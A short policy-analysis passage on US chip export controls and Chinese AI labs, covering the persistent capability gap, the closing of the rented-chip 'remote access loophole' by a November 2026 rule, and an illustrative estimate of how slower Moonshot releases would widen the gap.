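Four years after the first export controls, Chinese labs are no further behind than they were at R1's release and may be closer, which is awkward for anyone who expected the controls to widen the gap. Chips may still matter, because without the controls there might have been no gap at all. But Amazon can buy all the American chips it can pay for, and its open model is about three months behind Moonshot's. Talent, effort and a willingness to copy must therefore explain a good deal of how well a lab does.

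### The rule on rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese lab could use restricted chips by renting time on a cluster in another country, sending its data over the internet and getting a trained model back. No chip entered China, so no controlled export took place. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, called this the "remote access loophole".

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this loophole. How much the rule hurts Chinese labs will depend on how much of their computing they rent abroad and how well the US enforces it.

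Moonshot makes the best open-weight model, so a delay in its releases would widen the gap noticeably, though not enormously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of its models is two months behind the frontier at release and falls further behind until the next one. With six months between releases, Moonshot is five months behind on average. If losing rented chips stretched the interval to a year, the average would be eight months, or more if the shortage also made each model weaker. Other Chinese labs could release models during some of the wait if they have their own chips.
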